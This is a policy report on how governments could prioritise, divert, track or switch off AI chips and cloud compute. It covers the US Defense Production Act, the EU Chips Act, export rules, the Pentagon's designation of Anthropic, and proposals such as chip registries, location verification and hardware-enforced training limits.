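The regulation covers services as well as goods, so a rated order could probably apply to cloud capacity. A developer that rents compute is more exposed than one that has bought its chips. A seller can divert goods ready for delivery, but it cannot take back chips a customer already owns. A cloud provider delivers its service day by day, so it can divert the capacity for the remaining months of a contract.

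Chip owners can refuse a rated order for something they produce only for their own use and have not sold for two years. This exception could cover a company that has never rented out its chips, but not Google, which rents out TPUs. SpaceX lost the exception for part of its fleet when it began renting to Anthropic. Companies that have made such sales must accept rated orders up to the amount, or the share of output, sold in the past two years. The rules also apply to deliveries between divisions of a company, so Google DeepMind could have to wait behind a rated order even though its parent company owns the chips.

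Ratings have no legal force abroad. BIS could make Nvidia send chips it holds in the United States to the Pentagon first, and a rating could bind TSMC's plants in Arizona, but it could not make TSMC prioritize an order in Taiwan. The Pentagon has arrangements with some allies for requesting priority from their companies. The 2016 rules list seven such allies, including the Netherlands and Britain but not Taiwan.

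The power can also help one developer at another's expense. A contractor with a rated order may ask permission to use the rating to buy computers it needs for the work. An AI developer with a Pentagon contract could therefore ask to get chips before its rivals. Officials can refuse a request meant to gain a competitive advantage, and no one may use a rating to get more than the contract needs.

The Commerce Department can issue allocation orders if rated orders would not secure enough supply or would severely disrupt the civilian economy. These orders can reserve part of a company's capacity, cap how much anyone uses for a given purpose, or divert a facility from one purpose to another. An allocation order could in principle divert a training cluster to military work. Commerce can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only if it finds the material scarce and essential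 to defence and the president approves the finding. Allocation orders cannot require a company to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

No public record shows the government using either power to take AI chips or cloud capacity from a developer. The Pentagon gives many of its contracts priority ratings, so suppliers may have filled some AI chip orders under those ratings without anyone noticing a delay. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

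In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's software, not its chips. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that whether the Act allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen to blacklist the company instead, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication.

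Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) reported in June that the Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026. The administration was still invoking it in October to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. If the Act lapsed, the government could still place priority orders for the military under a separate power in the Selective Service Act.

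### Priority orders in the European Union

The EU's power is narrower and comes with more warning. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Chips Act, requires the member states' governments to declare a crisis first, for up to a year at a time. They can do so only if a chip shortage seriously threatens critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The European Commission may then order certain chip plants to serve those sectors first, including plants with a special status under the Act and others that accepted the possibility when they took public money. A plant that obeys is not liable for breaking contracts governed by member states' law, but only to the extent that the breach was strictly necessary, a limit that the wording of the American protection from liability does not include.

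This power could have little effect on an AI developer's training compute today, because no plant in the EU makes the processors that frontier developers use. It covers semiconductors but not cloud services, so the Commission cannot use it to directly claim time on a European data centre.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Chips Act (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The proposed Chips Act 2.0 includes priority orders, information requests and joint purchasing, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The new law would matter more to developers if Europe attracted plants for advanced processors.

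### Putting American buyers first

A domestic-first rule makes foreign customers wait until American orders are filled, and takes nothing from American customers. The best-known proposal is the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren supported. Before exporting advanced chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a seller would have had to certify that American buyers had been given the first chance to buy them, that no American order was waiting, and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms.

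Nvidia opposed the bill and denied that its foreign sales deprived American customers. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported it. The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

A month later, BIS adopted part of the idea by allowing H200 sales to China only if they do not delay American orders. This rule is in force, but it has had little to apply to since Nvidia stopped those shipments. It also gives American developers no clear way to enforce their place in the queue. If they suspect Nvidia of serving a Chinese buyer first, they can complain to BIS, but BIS decides whether to act.

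Members of both parties now want chip export limits in the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) names four bills that lawmakers are drawing on, and the GAIN AI Act is not among them. The push gained momentum when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he had resigned in a scandal. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that, as of that date, a proposed Senate amendment would have banned exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, while the version the House had passed had nothing comparable. If Congress bans these sales outright, a rule about which buyers come first will matter much less.

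The GAIN AI Act would not have affected developers in France or Japan. A version covering all exports would have put their orders behind every American one, which would have amounted to an export ban for as long as Nvidia had a domestic backlog.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

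Three days later Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On the broadest reading, Hegseth's announcement barred any defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are defence contractors, so Anthropic would have lost its main sources of compute. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein called this reading "effectively a death sentence".

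The formal order was much narrower. In early March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under those terms, Amazon could not use Claude on a Pentagon project but could still rent chips to Anthropic, and Nvidia and Broadcom could still supply the company.

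The later contracts support this interpretation, since Google, Amazon and SpaceX, all Pentagon contractors, signed large compute deals with Anthropic that spring. The designation could still have affected Anthropic's compute indirectly by reducing the revenue that pays for it, but revenue kept growing quickly.

The Pentagon had used two laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them.

| | Section 3252 (Pentagon procurement law) | FASCSA (2018 supply-chain security law) |
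|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Enforcing contract limits in good faith is not sabotage by an adversary | Training Claude to refuse tasks "manipulates" the product, whatever the motive |

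The California court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On the second designation, the appeals court ruled instead that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic was challenging the ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the ban on its products in Pentagon work remained in force.

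The appeals ruling makes it easier to designate an American company but does not make the designation a ban on supplying it. Suppliers might still avoid the company to be safe. The technology trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain.

BIS's Entity List restricts chip supplies more directly. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, the Southeast Asian cloud company under investigation over chips for China, so suppliers now need a licence to sell to it. But the list controls exports and similar transfers, so it is not designed to stop an American host from serving an American developer within the United States.

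### Emergency needs and dependable contracts

Of these powers, the government has publicly used only the H200 condition to decide who comes first for AI chips.

| Power | Effect on a developer's compute | Used so far |
|---|---|---|
| US priority order | Chips or cloud service wait behind a rated order | No public case involving AI compute |
| US allocation order | A supplier must reserve or divert capacity | No public case involving AI compute |
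| EU priority order | Chips from some European plants go to critical sectors first | No public case involving AI compute |
| H200 export condition | Chinese buyers wait behind American ones | In force since January 2026 |
| GAIN AI Act | Would have given American buyers first refusal | Never became law |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | None directly | Used on Anthropic's products, not its compute |

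The case for priority powers is strongest in a crisis such as a blockade of Taiwan. Almost no new chips would arrive, and existing contracts would leave most capacity with whoever had signed first. An air-defence system or a hospital network might need some of that capacity within days, but ordering new capacity normally takes a year or more. Without the protection from lawsuits, a host would have to choose between disobeying the government and paying its customers damages.

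The government can use the Defense Production Act without compelling companies. When the war with Iran ran down American weapons stocks, Trump invoked a part of the Act that lets companies cooperate through voluntary agreements, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Opponents worry more about how governments use such powers outside a crisis. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider definition of national defence. Warren, who supports a strong Act, said that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic gives these objections weight, because the Pentagon made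 its threat during an argument over contract terms, not a shortage of computers. The American priority power doesn't require a declared emergency, so developers lack the public signal they would have in Europe.

Rated orders have affected foreign customers before. In 2021 the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that it could not get American filters and bags. Its suppliers had put rated orders for American vaccines first, even though India was a friendly country and the company was an established customer.

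In ordinary times, a developer would probably lose little compute to rated orders, because the government needs little compared with what the largest hosts rent out, and a rated order may take only what its programme needs. In a war or blockade, the government would need more, and replacements would become impossible to find. A developer can ask its host to stop charging for diverted capacity and to supply the next chips that become available. It could also hold some capacity abroad, where American ratings have no legal force, but new chips for those sites may need export licences, and the local government may have its own emergency powers.

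## Proposals to govern compute through chips and clouds

The US government already decides which countries may import AI chips, and it can order suppliers to serve government projects first. Some researchers and legislators also want governments to use chips and cloud services to control how developers train AI models. The mildest proposals would add duties for developers of the largest models, as EU law already does. The most ambitious would create an international system that could stop large training runs worldwide. Developers can plan around published conditions more easily than around officials' case-by-case decisions, but several proposals would also let governments switch chips off.

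### Why regulators turn to compute

A regulator would ideally judge a model by what it can do, but developers often learn that only after training it. They know beforehand how much compute they plan to use. Ansari explains that compute is also easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect the buildings and power that large training runs need, sellers can withhold chips, and regulators can count a run's operations.

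In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each kind of dual-use equipment that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59. He and his co-authors had estimated that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip, so regulators could leave almost all other computing alone.

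Most proposals focus on training because training a model takes far more chips in one place than running it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few. Once copies of a dangerous model exist, officials would have to watch very small clusters too.

Engineers could apply some controls today, but others would first need years of research. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

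| Ansari's rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems exist | Reporting rules, cloud hosts' usage records, inspections |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires research | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
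| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that start only after several governments sign digitally |

He found that an international treaty would depend most on mechanisms that still need research.

### Reporting and licensing training runs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, covered clusters as well as models. It applied to clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast internal links. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed on 16-bit numbers.

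A fixed threshold ages quickly. The table assumes that chips run at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H100s | 143 days | 3.9 years |
| 16,000 H100s, as for Llama 3 405B | 18 days | 6 months |
| 300,000 H100e, as at Colossus 1 | 1 day | 10 days |

Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and review it regularly. But as algorithms improve, a higher threshold will miss more capable models. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10^25 in about two years, and at the faster rate in seven months. Lowering the threshold, however, would burden more harmless models.

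A company could also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A rule on training runs would cover the teacher, but one limited to released models would not.

Belfield suggests that governments could move from requiring notification to requiring approval in stages. Developers would first tell the government about a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for permission, as companies do before launching a rocket. Governments would let only compliant companies build up large stocks of advanced chips.

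Reporting requirements hardly affect a developer's access to compute, because they take no chips away. Waiting for approval to train a model could be expensive. At the price Anthropic agreed with Nscale, about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, a month's wait on a one-gigawatt cluster would cost about $1.3 billion. The developer could use the chips to serve customers while it waited, but its next model would still be late.

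A licence could also make access steadier. Developers would find it easier to plan around a regulator with published tests and a deadline than around the export restrictions and blacklisting that Anthropic faced in 2026, as long as other officials could not stop a developer that had passed.

The federal government has not restored Biden's reporting rule. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models.

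### What cloud hosts can see

Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers supply. Cloud hosts could check these figures because, for billing, they already record how many chips customers use, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use. Software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, a host that ran 10,000 large jobs a year would mislabel about 500. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work.

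Customers can also hide a large training run by splitting it among cloud providers. A study by the research organisation RAND calculated that someone could have trained BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 runs of 10^22 operations on different clouds. Each provider would have seen only a small job, so providers would have to share information to detect the full run.

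Methods for training over ordinary internet connections make it easier to split a training run across sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and in one such project the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their size limit, but lower limits would bring more ordinary users under supervision. The internet scholar Milton Mueller thinks controlling AI compute is unrealistic because it would mean controlling distributed computing in general.

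Developers that own their data centres would escape this supervision more easily than renters because they have no host to report on them. Outsiders can still detect a large site from its power use and heat, but power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. A developer that rents has to trust its host with more information about its plans, and the host may also be a competitor.

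### A registry of chips

Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every transfer from the factory until the owner destroys it, so that officials can follow chips after the sale. He estimates that reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. That list now looks too short, because AMD supplies some of the largest developers, and neoclouds and other smaller buyers account for a large share of Nvidia's sales.

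Under Belfield's plan, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were missing, a random check of 50 would find at least one missing 99.5% of the time. If only one in a hundred were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. They would also have to test the chips electronically, since smugglers have moved serial-number labels onto dummies.

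A registry would work better for future chips than for existing ones. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track because so few plants make them. A registry would probably miss chips already smuggled into China, because they leave few records.

An honest host could use its registry entry to show that its chips are where they should be, which might speed up its next export licence. But officials would also learn from the registry which chips to claim with a priority order and who was using them. Ansari passes on a warning that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse such records.

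### Checking where a chip is

Officials can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds over fibre.

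A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The test's weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who extracted it could leave a small device near the server to reply while the chip itself moved to China. The test is also less useful near a border, where an area a few hundred kilometres across can include two countries.

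Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari reviews, estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Congress has spent more than a year on a bill to require such checks. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make sellers equip exported AI chips with location verification. Two months later, a draft replacement, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would allow a year and accept on-site audits or a US company's certification instead of signal timing. It would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, and it would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry.

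The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a light version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It made neither tracking nor remote shut-off compulsory and let Commerce waive some requirements, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost the government about $12 million by 2031 (CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026)). The House Rules Committee (2026) published a June text that called for "reliable verification" of whether a chip had gone illegally to a country of concern.

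On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the bill needed from lawmakers to enter the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The package, which Congress has not yet passed, would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

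Nvidia itself has already begun to require chip tracking. In early November it made its Fleet Intelligence software a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official partners, which get preferential access to its chips (Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026)). On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos* (2026), Nvidia has not given a start date, named the chips covered or explained what happens to companies that refuse.

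Each Nvidia data-centre GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's verification server (CafeF, *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), fewer than half as many as Colossus 1 holds.

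Nvidia had long resisted government requirements of this kind. In August 2025 it insisted that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies the same argument to location checks. A check that only reports location is less risky than a kill switch, because a hacker who defeated the check could falsify the location but would not gain a way to stop the chip. Software that sends readings out of a data centre can still leak commercial information.

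Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible back doors, according to Vietnam Star. Chinese buyers who believe that American chips track them have another reason to choose Huawei chips, which an American tracking system would not cover.

Location checks could make access more reliable for developers that rent computing capacity abroad. The July 2025 draft anticipated larger and faster shipments to countries whose chips officials could track. But if a host rejects the software, Nvidia can now refuse it partner status and the higher priority for chips that comes with it. Barnett wants a stricter design in which a chip works only while it can prove its location. Under that design, a network fault could stop a lawful training run.

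### Chips that enforce rules

Checking a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor that handles everything going in and out. This processor could record the chip's work and sign statements about it. If someone opened the enclosure, the system would erase its secret keys and could blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

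If two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a second processor beside each chip could count its operations, and the processors in a cluster could add up their counts. The developer could show inspectors a signed statement that the total stayed within the limit without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. The same hardware could block any run that exceeded the limit.

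Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. They suggest that the second processor could block the AI chip unless it received regular updates, such as every three months. Whoever controlled the updates could stop the chips by withholding them. At that interval, a developer would have at most three months' warning. Buying its chips outright would not protect it, and neither would switching hosts if every new chip had the same system.

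The approval rule matters as much as the hardware. Suppose five governments share control of the updates, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing in a given year.

| Who must approve | Chance that the chips stop in a given year |
|---|---|
| One government alone | 5% |
| All five governments | 23% |
| Any three of the five | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity gives every government a veto, so it makes access less secure than relying on one government. A majority rule makes access much more secure, but only if governments decide independently. If three of the five always followed the same leader, the risk of losing access would return to 5%.

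Petrie has also designed a simpler off-switch, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block needs a fresh licence to keep its part of the chip working. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors, but Ansari doubts that blocks so small could resist attacks that measure a chip's power use. RAND describes another version that would slow a GPU to 1% of its speed when its licence expired.

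None of this is close to deployment. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common. By that estimate, if chipmakers started now, the chips would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Engineers don't know how much the second processor would slow the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version will work, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

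Tampering is a limited problem because, although a government laboratory could open and alter a chip, doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much. A flaw hidden in the design or at the factory would be more dangerous because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends making chips that show evidence of tampering, which inspectors could find later, rather than trying to make chips that nobody can break.

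Countries that import chips would have strong grounds to object, since a remote switch would give power over their data centres to the states that control the chip supply. Petrie and colleagues propose sharing that power and making the design public so each country can check it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for these schemes, can inspect a nuclear plant but cannot shut it down remotely.

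### Trading chip access for safety rules

Belfield proposes an international Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new agency would check whether each member regulates frontier AI to an agreed standard. Members could buy large numbers of advanced chips, but a country that failed the check could not do so until it complied. The chip-producing countries, all of them American partners, could start the agreement on their own.

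Belfield expects access to chips to be a strong incentive because stockpiles age quickly. A country that left the agreement would keep its existing chips but fall behind as members installed newer ones. Belfield would build the system in stages, beginning with a registry and random audits.

For a developer in the United Arab Emirates, such an agreement could be an improvement. Its chip imports would depend on published standards, with a way to regain access after a failure to meet them, instead of on BIS's current rules. But a company that followed every safety rule could still lose its chip supply if its country failed an inspection.

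Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, divide the world into countries with and without chips, and possibly antagonise China. In 2024 he thought the amount of smuggling was small, but Epoch AI's later estimate makes the smuggling objection more serious.

The proposal's political basis has also weakened since Belfield wrote in September 2024, when he could build on Biden's reporting rules. The agency that would judge countries does not exist, and he expected the process to take years or decades. The IAEA took 13 years after its founding to agree on its standard inspection rules.

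### A system that could pause training

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which studies risks from advanced AI, wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development, though he does not call for an immediate halt. In the system he describes, states would ban training runs above a set size, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and send every new chip there. They would also restrict research that made powerful models easier to train, and inspect one another's compliance. Companies could keep running existing models.

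Under a government ban on training, many training runs would have to stop, but the chips would still be useful. Anthropic, which spends most of its compute budget on training, research and internal use, could move some of those chips to serving customers, but it might not find enough paying work for all of them. It would probably still owe its hosts their minimum payments, since the main grounds for ending its largest contracts do not include such a ban.

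Mutual inspection would be the hardest part to negotiate, especially at military sites. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite their distrust. If states could not trust the monitoring devices, they could switch their chips off and let rivals confirm it, but they would also lose the use of their existing models.

Barnett warns that governments could lose this option without noticing. Untracked chips may spread too widely, algorithms may improve until small clusters can train dangerous models, or a company may train one that nobody can prove it has deleted. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on one disk. Because nobody knows when it will be too late, he advises acting early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution at any time, so it is most persuasive for cheap measures such as tracking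 new chips.

His advice on sales would burden developers more. He suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centres that officials can track. A small developer would then have to rent computing capacity, and its cloud provider could refuse to renew the contract.

### Keeping production concentrated or spreading it

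Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain an asset that governments should preserve. With few factories, officials can count new chips as they leave the plant, and a handful of states can enforce an agreement. He therefore wants controls on chipmaking equipment to continue, or at least wants governments to keep the equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future inspections. Ansari agrees that governing chips depends on this concentration but warns that it may end before the most useful mechanisms are ready.

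The same concentration is the greatest danger for anyone who needs chips, because a blockade of Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply. Rules about safe training would not restore it. The US government is spending heavily to move chip production to the United States. On 3 December, President Trump predicted that the country would have almost half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). TSMC's building plans still favour Taiwan, which makes that very unlikely for advanced chips.

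Vinicius Santana Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, worries about countries that own almost no AI chips. Only 39 countries host large public cloud sites, and 30 of those offer GPUs, according to research he cites in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative makes these countries more dependent on foreign providers and pushes users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. His evidence shows that people evade controls, but not that wider access would make them easier to supervise. He still supports controlling hardware through chips that can prove how their owners use them, under an international body.

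Governments can spread chip factories across more countries without adding chipmakers. TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan reduce the danger from a blockade of Taiwan while keeping production under one company, in countries that already cooperate on export controls. Inspectors would have more sites to visit but wouldn't need to persuade another company to cooperate. This would satisfy Barnett's minimum condition and make chip supplies safer, though developers would still have only one main manufacturer.

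A second independent manufacturer would help developers more, because they could turn to it when TSMC ran short or a government blocked a sale. It would also weaken any agreement that relied on withholding chips. China is building such an alternative with SMIC and Huawei, and a model that Ansari cites suggests that very strict export controls speed up such efforts. If Huawei's output grows by 2030 as much as Epoch AI thinks possible, an agreement among today's chip-producing countries could not pause Chinese training unless China joined it.
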